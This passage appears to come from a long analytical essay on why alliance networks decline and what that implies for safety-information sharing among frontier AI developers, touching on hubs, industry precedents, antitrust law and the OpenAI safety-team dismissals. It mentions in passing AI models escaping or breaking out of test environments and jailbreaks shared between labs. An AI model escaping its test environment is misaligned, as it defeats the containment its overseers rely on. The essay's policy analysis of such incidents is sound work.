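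The data cover 7,962 organisations in the global computer industry from 1996 to 2005. They come from SDC Platinum, which Tomasello and colleagues also used, but they include agreements such as joint marketing as well as research. Gulati and colleagues assumed that each partnership lasted five years, and used an algorithm to sort the largest component into clusters. New bridging ties per firm rose until 2000 and then fell. Paths between firms shortened until 2000 and then lengthened. New ties within clusters also fell after 2000, which the theory had not predicted.

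Despite this decline, the network grew from 374 organisations in early 1996 to 6,221 in early 2004, whereas Tomasello and colleagues found only about 90 firms in the computer hardware network by 2002–05. Bridges also rose from 7% of ties within the largest component in 1996 to 14% in 2004. The two studies therefore describe different kinds of decline. Their early figures are also hard to reconcile, because Gulati and colleagues' network in early 1996 was smaller than the hardware network of 1994–97, even though they counted more kinds of agreement and assumed that agreements lasted longer.

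The evidence that partners grew alike is indirect. Gulati and colleagues found that the variety of industries and patent classes among firms in the largest component fell after 2000. This measure describes which firms were in the network and doesn't show what they had learned from one another. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because clusters should become alike before firms lose interest in bridges.

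Gulati and colleagues also checked whether an outside shock could explain the turning point. The number of partners a firm had in 1995–99 correlated at 0.84 with the number it had in 2000–04, compared with 0.38 in a study of a shock to the steel industry. The leading firms therefore mostly kept their positions. But a shock that hit all firms about equally would also leave the ranking intact, so this test can't rule out that kind of shock. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may apply only to the computer industry.

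### When partners have nothing left to trade

*Network structure and the diffusion of knowledge* (Cowan and Jonard, 2004) models informal exchange as barter. Each member of a network repeatedly meets its direct contacts, and two members trade knowledge only if both gain. In the model, average knowledge ends up highest when about 10% of links are long-distance and the rest are local, and differences between members are also smallest relative to the average in that case. Tomasello and colleagues cite this model for the idea that exchange makes firms' knowledge more alike.

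An invented example shows how barter can end a partnership. Each of two firms leads the other by 8 units of knowledge in its own speciality. At every meeting, each firm closes half of the gap in its partner's speciality, and its net gain is what it learns minus 1.5 units. Between meetings, each firm adds new knowledge in its own speciality.

| New knowledge between meetings | Worth of 1st meeting | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
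|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Firms that discover nothing new stop after two meetings, while firms that add 2 units each time never have a reason to stop. For firms that add 1 unit each time, the fourth meeting isn't worth holding, but skipping it lets the gap widen until the next one is worth 1.88, so they end up meeting every other time. Gulati and colleagues likewise suspect that small worlds come and go repeatedly.

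*Structural Holes, Innovation and the Distribution of Ideas* (Cowan and Jonard, 2006) compares traders, who barter their knowledge, with givers, who share it without demanding anything in return. Knowledge spreads more efficiently when members give than when they trade. A giver also has no reason to stop sharing when its partner runs out of things to offer.

### When enough routes already exist

Tomasello and colleagues offer an alternative explanation based on multiconnectivity, firms' wish for many independent routes to other firms. In a sparse network, a link between distant groups opens many new routes. Once the network is dense, a firm can gain more routes by adding links with nearby firms, so it lets its distant partnerships lapse.

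In König and colleagues' model, a single link bridging two groups of firms adds less to the growth measure λ as the groups get larger. A link between two isolated firms raises λ by 1. A bridge between two pairs raises it by 0.62, between two fully linked groups of five by 0.24, and between two fully linked groups of ten by 0.11. If a link costs 0.2, the groups of five keep their bridge and the groups of ten drop it.

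The calculation counts only routes, so the groups of ten would drop the bridge even if they still knew completely different things. This account differs from Gulati and colleagues' theory on that point, but alliance databases don't record what firms know, so it is hard to tell from them which is right. The regressions behind the multiconnectivity account also supported it only weakly.

### Causes outside the network

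Melissa Schilling attributes changes in alliance networks to technology. In *Technology Shocks, Alliances, and Organizational Fields*, she argues that the rise of the internet made firms in many industries unsure which products and partners they would need. An alliance is quicker to arrange than an acquisition or a new research programme, and easier to reverse. Information technology accounted for 26% of alliances in 1990 and 58% in 1995, and its share then dropped sharply. Alliances directly or indirectly connected 58% of the organisations in Schilling's network in 1992–94, but only 9% in 1999–2001.

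When Schilling removed information technology firms from the network for 1996–98, the half dominated by electronics broke into pieces, while the half dominated by chemicals and medicine barely changed. This is good evidence that these firms held much of the network together. The evidence that the internet caused the boom is weaker. The number of new information technology alliances correlated with the growth rate of internet hosts at 0.62, but this is based on only about 16 yearly figures. The later published version, *Technology Shocks, Technological Collaboration, and Innovation Outcomes*, concludes only that a shock "may have provoked" the surge.

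The stock market fall after 2000 came too late to start the decline, because information technology alliances had crashed almost five years earlier. The fall is closer in time to the turning point that Gulati and colleagues identify. They suggest that the failure of ambitious partnerships from the late 1990s made firms wary of distant partners. They also point to common standards such as the programming language Java, which let companies cheaply make their products work together. This reduced the need for joint projects between clusters, so a link could lapse because it had served its purpose.

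Companies may also have bought other companies instead of allying with them. Acquisitions appear to have outnumbered alliances by a growing margin from the mid-1990s, but companies can also choose alliances over acquisitions. According to EY, large drug companies spent about 1.5 times as much on alliances as on acquisitions in roughly the two years from the start of 2020.

Some industries recovered, and any explanation also has to account for them. *Characteristics of innovation-driven interfirm alliances, 1957-2006* (Frankort and Hagedoorn, 2017) uses a different database, which covers 14,377 alliances. Information technology had the most new alliances until about 2000. Biotechnology and pharmaceuticals then took the lead, and their yearly number of new alliances rose by more than 160% by 2006. Schilling notes that this database overrepresents biotechnology alliances, but the pharmaceutical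 network in Tomasello and colleagues' data also had more firms in 2006–09 than at the general peak. A cause specific to information technology explains this difference between industries more easily than a process that should affect every dense network.

### After 2009

Later figures for the drug industry show continued activity but no simple recovery. BioCentury (2018) counted 17 new research partnerships between companies in 2013 and 69 in 2017. Half of those in 2017 involved one large drug company, and none involved two. New public-private partnerships, however, fell from 302 in 2013 to about 220–250 a year. McKinsey's *Pulse check* reports that acquisitions and partnerships together fell from 4,900 in 2020 to about 3,200 in 2023. Both kinds of deal declined, so one was not simply replacing the other.

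These sources count different things, and none of them maps a network. A rise from 17 partnerships to 69 could have rebuilt a large connected component or created dozens of separate pairs. Figures for drug companies can't show whether alliances in the computer industry recovered.

### Would the same causes end safety sharing?

Gulati and colleagues' mechanism works only if partners start out different and become alike. Frontier developers may already have similar safety methods, and firms that keep finding the same things have little to trade, however fast they find them. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, OpenAI was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. In 2026 the two companies separately discovered weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

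New models do keep producing new safety knowledge, as in the third row of the barter table. Similarity between developers can also make that knowledge more valuable. Computer companies in the 1990s wanted partners that knew something different, but a jailbreak found in one model is most useful to a developer whose model has the same weakness. OpenAI's warning in July 2026 helped Anthropic because Anthropic's tests had also been reaching the internet. Becoming alike could therefore strengthen developers' reason to share vulnerabilities and incidents, though the original argument still applies to research methods.

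Multiconnectivity fits the Frontier Model Forum better. In Gulati and colleagues' network, firms never formed more than 1% of the possible bridging ties, but the Forum's agreement covers all 15 pairs of its six members. Another deal between two members would open no new route, though it may carry more detail. OpenAI and Anthropic did not repeat their 2025 tests, which fits this account, but a single abandoned deal could have many other explanations. By the same logic, members have little reason to admit outsiders. If one member linked with xAI, the members' λ would rise from 5 to only 5.03, while xAI's would rise from 0 to 5.03.

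However, a company that only wants to hear about dangers needs just one reliable source. A second is useful mainly in case the first stops reporting them.

The technology wave has not ended, so Schilling's explanation for the fall doesn't yet apply. Her explanation for the rise may not fit either. Firms in the 1990s sought partners to exploit an opportunity, while incidents and political pressure seem to have prompted much of the recent safety activity. The White House played a part in both the planned Standards Authority and the September accord. Collaboration that starts this way could fade when officials lose interest, even if developers still have a lot to learn from one another. Legislation could also replace it, and a developer that must report to a regulator may see less reason to keep up a voluntary channel.

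If AI companies' share prices fell, their safety teams could shrink and have less time for outsiders. Acquisitions threaten the third-party hubs around developers more than the links between developers. A developer that bought an evaluator would probably stop it from working for rivals. Hiring from the hubs can have a similar but milder effect. Korbak and Balesni, for example, both moved from third-party hubs to OpenAI.

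Tomasello and colleagues found that new firms drove most of the growth in alliance networks. Few frontier developers are left to join the Forum, apart from xAI and some companies outside the United States, so its membership could stop growing even if existing members don't lose interest.

### Early signs of decline

Each explanation implies a different first symptom. These are inferences from the accounts above, and no one has tested them on AI developers.

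| Cause | Likely first sign |
|---|---|
| Members come to know the same things | Members share fewer items, and more of what they receive is old news to them |
| Enough routes already exist | Deals between two companies lapse while the Forum stays busy |
| The technology settles down | New models bring fewer new kinds of finding |
| Money runs short | Companies cut safety staff, and sharing falls on every channel |
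| A developer buys an evaluator | The evaluator's other clients leave |
| Political pressure fades | Sharing jumps after each incident and then dies down, and companies miss their deadlines |
| Insiders turn away newcomers | Excluded developers set up a rival body |

The Forum and the planned Standards Authority could share the work, so a second body isn't in itself a sign of a split. A split would look more like Meta staying in the Forum while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI moved their incident reports to the Authority. A member's departure would be easy to see but might come late, since a company can keep its seat for years after it stops contributing.

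Fewer shared items could also mean that developers had fixed more weaknesses, or that a common standard had made some warnings unnecessary, just as Java made some joint projects unnecessary. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many items members shared and how many were new to the recipients. The Forum publishes neither figure.

A record from 2023 to 2026 is too short to show a cycle. Alliance networks grew for about 11 years before they began to shrink, but the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement only in March 2025.

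## What happens to knowledge that passes through a hub

A channel for sharing knowledge can stay open for years and still deliver little. When developers share through a central body, each item can be lost at an extra step, where the people at that body decide what to do with it.

### Six agreements or fifteen

Six developers need six agreements to connect through one third-party hub, but 15 to connect every pair directly. Ten developers need 10 agreements with a hub and 45 without one, and an eleventh would have to negotiate one more with a hub or ten more without. A single contract that everybody signs, like the Frontier Model Forum's, also avoids 15 separate negotiations, though the Forum's took a year to prepare.

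Passing knowledge through a hub is less reliable than sharing it directly, because a hub puts two steps between any two developers. Suppose each step passes on an item with probability 0.8. A direct link then delivers it 80% of the time, and a hub delivers it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. A hub also makes it more likely that every developer misses the same item. In a group of six developers, if the first step fails, the other five all miss the item, whereas five direct links rarely all fail at once.

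| Arrangement | Agreements | Chance that a given developer hears | Chance that nobody hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links | 15 | 80% | 0.03% |
| One hub | 6 | 64% | 20% |
| One hub, each step at 0.9 | 6 | 81% | 10% |
| Two independent hubs | 12 | 87% | 4% |

A hub with full-time staff may be more careful than an engineer with other work to do, and routing reports through it is as reliable as direct links once each step works about 89% of the time. A second hub improves reliability further, but it brings the number of agreements to 12, only three fewer than linking every developer directly. It also helps only if the two hubs fail independently, which isn't the case when a developer's own lawyers block a report before it reaches either hub.

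If developers with direct links could forward what they receive, each would miss fewer than one item in a thousand, because an item could arrive by so many routes. Few companies would allow forwarding of dangerous material, since they would lose track of who had it.

A failure or breach at the hub also affects every member at once. If the hub runs out of money, all 15 pairs of members lose contact. A thief who broke into it could take every member's unpublished jailbreaks.

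### What the hub does with a warning

The figure of 0.8 represents accidental message loss, but a hub has staff and interests of its own, and it can hold up a warning even when nobody wants to hide it. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did no serious harm. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied this reactor and similar ones to other utilities. One of its senior engineers wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but the question stalled between departments. Thirteen months after the memo, the company still had not sent new instructions, and operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake. Part of the core melted. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to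 investigate the accident, described the episode in its 1979 report.

Babcock & Wilcox didn't compete with the utilities. A hub that was a competitor would have had a further reason to keep quiet, because it has to weigh the benefit of a safer rival against the sales it might lose. It would probably pass on a warning about leaky test environments sooner than a training method that also made chatbots more useful. Delay is especially tempting because it is hard to prove that it was deliberate. A hub that withholds a report of a jailbreak for two weeks can fix its own model first and attribute the delay to paperwork. The other developers would expect this and share less with the hub.

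A third-party hub has no product to protect, but it depends on its sources. Suppose a developer sends an evaluator ten useful reports a year, and there is a 20% chance that the developer would stop if the evaluator passed one on against its wishes. By passing that report on, the evaluator would lose an average of two reports a year. An evaluator that wanted to learn as much as possible would withhold anything worth less than that, and one that depends on developers' fees would withhold more. It would also be most careful with whichever developer supplies the most reports.

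Consent rules make some of this filtering explicit. For its exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR wrote each company a private report. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control. Google therefore received a detailed report on its own models but could read only the non-public evidence about OpenAI's models that OpenAI had cleared.

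Some filtering helps the recipients. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague mandate can leave members with too many items that lack context or clear relevance, while other items never reach the people who need them. The Forum lets members use what they receive to improve safeguards, detection systems or safety tests, for instance, but not to improve a product in general. This restriction makes sharing less risky for the source, although it can't remove what an engineer has learned from a rival's report.

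Anonymity is harder to offer in a small group. If one of six developers reports an accident without giving its name, each of the others has five suspects, or four if it guesses that a friendly developer would have told it directly. One detail about the product involved might narrow the list to one. The hub can remove that detail, but another developer may need it to work out whether it has the same problem.

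### Nuclear power, aviation and banking

Other industries have run safety hubs for decades. The Frontier Model Forum names nuclear energy and aviation as examples to learn from, but financial cybersecurity faces threats more like AI's.

| | Nuclear power: INPO | Aviation: ASIAS | Banking: FS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members must send | Reports of significant events and equipment failures; they must also admit inspectors | Flight data and employees' safety reports, once an airline has chosen to join | Nothing beyond their fees; sharing is voluntary |
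| What they get back | Analyses of other plants' events, required fixes and a grade | National trends and a comparison with the average airline | Alerts and technical signs of attacks |
| What protects them | Confidential reports and grades | Removal of names, limits on punishment, exemption from public-records requests | Anonymous submission, limits on forwarding, a federal law of 2015 |

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every operator of a US nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each site about every two years, and INPO reveals the resulting grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission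 withhold INPO reports from the public because the institute had supplied them voluntarily.

According to industry figures, the typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, output rose from about 56% of capacity to about 90%. INPO's contribution to these improvements is unclear, because the Commission tightened its rules after the accident and many plants later changed hands. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) attribute a 10% gain in operating efficiency to deregulation and mergers.

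The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives INPO much of the credit. His title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, which is close to the shared hazard in Gan's model of AI labs. But he also describes a case where peer pressure wasn't enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the Commission shut it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's leaders left. Inspections can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where the 1977 near miss happened, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

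Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which began in 2007, collects data from dozens of airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees it jointly with the industry, and MITRE, a non-profit, handles the data. An airline that gets unusually many ground-proximity warnings at one airport can check whether other airlines get them there too. If they do, the likely cause is the approach route rather than the airline's pilots.

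The industry often cites an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS existed for only the last year or two of that period, so it can't have caused most of the fall. US airlines then went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, and ASIAS may have contributed to that record, along with better aircraft and training.

Protecting the sources limits who can use their data. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own safety inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS, and in 2021 the same office reported that the FAA still had work to do before the system could predict risks. A hub also needs someone to act on what it holds. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators went through data the FAA already had and counted 15,214 occasions since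 October 2021 on which planes and helicopters had come too close there.

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) dates from 1999. A bank that sees an attack can warn the others through it anonymously and label the warning to show how far recipients may share it. Supporters point to 2012 and 2013, when members exchanged details of a wave of attacks that knocked American banks' websites offline. No public study has measured how many losses the centre has prevented.

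The evidence is better on how easily voluntary sharing declines. Under the 2015 law, the Department of Homeland Security runs a separate exchange for signs of cyberattacks. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of items shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The exchange stayed open throughout, and a count of its members would not have shown most of the decline.

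### What frontier AI lacks

INPO can demand reports, but frontier developers have no equivalent body among themselves. They must report incidents to authorities in California and the European Union, but they choose what to share with each other. No insurer rewards them for a good grade, and no regulator is ready to close a company that ignores its peers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

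AI developers also have no agreed way to count failures. INPO could compare nuclear plants and track the industry from year to year because an automatic reactor shutdown is an unambiguous event. AI developers don't publish how often their models leave a test environment, and a company that looked harder would find more cases. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its old test records, and a developer that didn't search its records would have reported none.

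Rivalry is probably the largest difference between AI developers and nuclear utilities or airlines. In 1979 most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies, so a better-run plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Pennsylvania. Airlines compete, but mainly over fares and routes, which a report of a ground-proximity warning doesn't reveal. When AI developers describe a failure, they may have to describe the product they sell. But rivalry needn't rule out sharing. In a model by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005), sharing security information is worth more to firms whose products are close substitutes.

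### The OpenAI dismissals

Information reaches a hub through people, and a company may disagree with its own staff about what they should pass on. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, its technical contact at OpenAI was Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whose dismissal became public on October 1, 2026.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had made its complaint about his dealings with METR orally, not in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI had accused her of something unrelated to METR, opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove that access. All three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model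 to the press.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The company said the firings followed a thorough investigation, according to a public statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It hasn't disclosed which rules it says the researchers broke.

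The two accounts of Korbak's case could both be partly true. OpenAI could have wanted METR to investigate and still objected to how, or how much, one employee told METR. The dismissals didn't stop that investigation, since METR had already published a detailed report in late August, as Chan notes. The researchers were more concerned about future investigations, and warned in their letter that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

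Even without such a decision, staff may be more cautious. If that lowered the probability of the first step in the earlier example from 0.8 to 0.5, an item's chance of reaching each of the other developers would fall from 64% to 40%. INPO is less exposed to this problem because its inspectors enter the plant and talk to many people. A developer could reduce the problem by writing down what its contact may hand over and who decides in doubtful cases, which would protect both the employee and the company's secrets.

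### When sharing breaks antitrust law

Companies also worry about how a court would judge their exchanges of information. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that a court won't consider any justification. Courts judge most exchanges of information under the rule of reason, by asking whether the exchange does competition more harm than good. The legal risk is greatest when a few firms dominate the market and tell each other about current prices, costs or production plans. In the *Container Corporation* case of 1969, the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had given each other their latest prices on request, although they had never agreed on what to charge.

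Unlike a jailbreak, a warning that an unreleased model can help design a virus also gives rivals information about what the model can do and when it might launch. Because there are so few frontier developers, lawyers will examine such a warning closely for antitrust risk.

Competitors can still violate antitrust law when they deal through a hub. In what lawyers call a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, the hub makes separate deals with several competitors, who also reach an understanding with one another, known as the rim. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us got toy makers to stop selling certain products to discount warehouse clubs. Each agreed on the condition that its rivals would do the same, and in 2000 an appeals court upheld the finding that this was a conspiracy among the toy makers. Without the rim there are only separate deals, which are much easier to defend.

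An evaluator that tells six developers about the same flaw does not create a rim, meaning an agreement among the developers themselves. It might create one if it told each developer that the others would delay their models provided everyone did. European Union guidelines from 2023 likewise warn that competitors can break the law by passing sensitive information through a third party.

A neutral body can lower the risk by removing launch dates and other commercial details before it passes anything on. For years, US agencies generally did not challenge surveys of hospital prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five hospitals contributed to each figure, with none contributing too large a share. They withdrew that policy in 2023. The next year, the Justice Department sued an intermediary, the software company RealPage, alleging that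 landlords gave it private rent data and received recommended rents in return. A safety hub's risk depends on what information it passes on and whether members use it to agree on anything.

### Is an exemption necessary?

On September 15, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he cited the airlines as a precedent. The airlines are a good precedent for sharing safety data but a poor one for jointly slowing AI development, because ASIAS, the aviation safety-data program, doesn't let airlines agree to cut flights.

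Anthropic's chief executive had just asked for permission to do the second of these things. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and antitrust exemptions. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

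The main contrary legal opinion is Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues that fear of the law is a central reason developers don't cooperate more. In-house lawyers can't tell researchers that they may simply call their counterparts at a rival, and the agencies made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. An agreement to delay models might even be illegal per se. The writers aren't neutral, since they developed a similar proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill to create an exemption. But they cite testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum. He said its members had been very cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it." OpenAI is a member, so its lawyers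 seem to have been more worried than Lehane was.

Much of the disagreement is about fear of legal risk, since Just Security accepts that some sharing is presumably already legal. It also says the 2015 cybersecurity law may not have moved the legal boundary much, and mainly gave companies certainty. FS-ISAC had by then operated for 16 years without that protection. Its members shared information during those years, though perhaps less than they would have with the protection.

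Miller sides more with Lehane in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* and argues that existing routes leave more room than the debate suggests. One route is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a plan. Just Security objects that this takes months. The delay is a serious problem for two researchers who urgently need to share a jailbreak, but less so for a permanent hub, which would need to ask only once about its categories and procedures. The electricity industry's research institute obtained such a letter in 2000 for a programme to exchange information on cyber threats. But a letter doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

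The bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further by exempting good-faith exchanges about listed risks, including theft by hostile states, biological and cyber weapons, and the loss of people's ability to oversee or contain an AI system. OpenAI's July warning about models escaping a test environment would probably qualify, but a finding about sycophancy wouldn't. The exemption would cover private organisations in general, including evaluators and forums. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal.

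The protection would help a company win a lawsuit but not prevent one, because the company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. Recipients would also need internal controls to stop the information from being used for other purposes.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit their models if they notified the Justice Department first. They wouldn't have to wait for approval, and the notice would stay secret. This part is much harder to defend than the rest. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

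Google endorsed the bill in July (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), so it and OpenAI seem to disagree on whether the law should change. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but Claims Journal gave any such proposal a slim chance of passing in 2026. Even the cybersecurity protection lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that a long-term renewal was still held up.

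Guidance from the agencies may be more likely than an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate a slower release of new capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. If they are comfortable with applying ordinary antitrust law to coordinated delays, they would presumably worry even less about a shared list of jailbreaks.

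### Who is left out

One of the Chamber's experts warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." A well-known example involves electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. When a standards association was about to approve plastic conduit around 1980, makers of steel conduit recruited new members to its annual meeting and voted the proposal down, citing fire safety. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld its victory in 1988.

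Critics fear something similar in AI. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration has described the exemption request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Stan reports that Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg have criticised the idea that AI companies could police themselves. Smaller developers and those that release open models could miss members' private warnings and face standards written around closed models. Just Security, which favours more cooperation, notes that neither xAI (now SpaceXAI) nor any start-up belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

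The Forum replies that it started with the companies most directly engaged with these risks, and that it plans to admit other developers and share safety tools to raise the standard across the industry. Supporters of the Senate bill add that its protection would cover small companies, which can least afford a long legal review before they call a rival.

Keeping some groups small also reduces the risk of leaks. If each member had a 2% chance of leaking a dangerous item, the chance of at least one leak would be 11% with six members and 45% with 30. A developer of open models would also benefit less from learning about a secret jailbreak, because it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, though it could still train its next model to resist the attack.

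None of this justifies withholding a warning like the one about leaky test environments from outsiders, since it helps defenders far more than attackers. INPO admits every nuclear operator because an accident at the worst plant would hurt all the others, and the same argument applies to AI developers if a disaster at one would lead to regulation of them all. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, including small banks that pay lower fees, and uses labels to limit how widely each warning is shared. The Forum could likewise restrict a method for making weapons to a few specialists while sending most other warnings to any developer that agreed to its rules.
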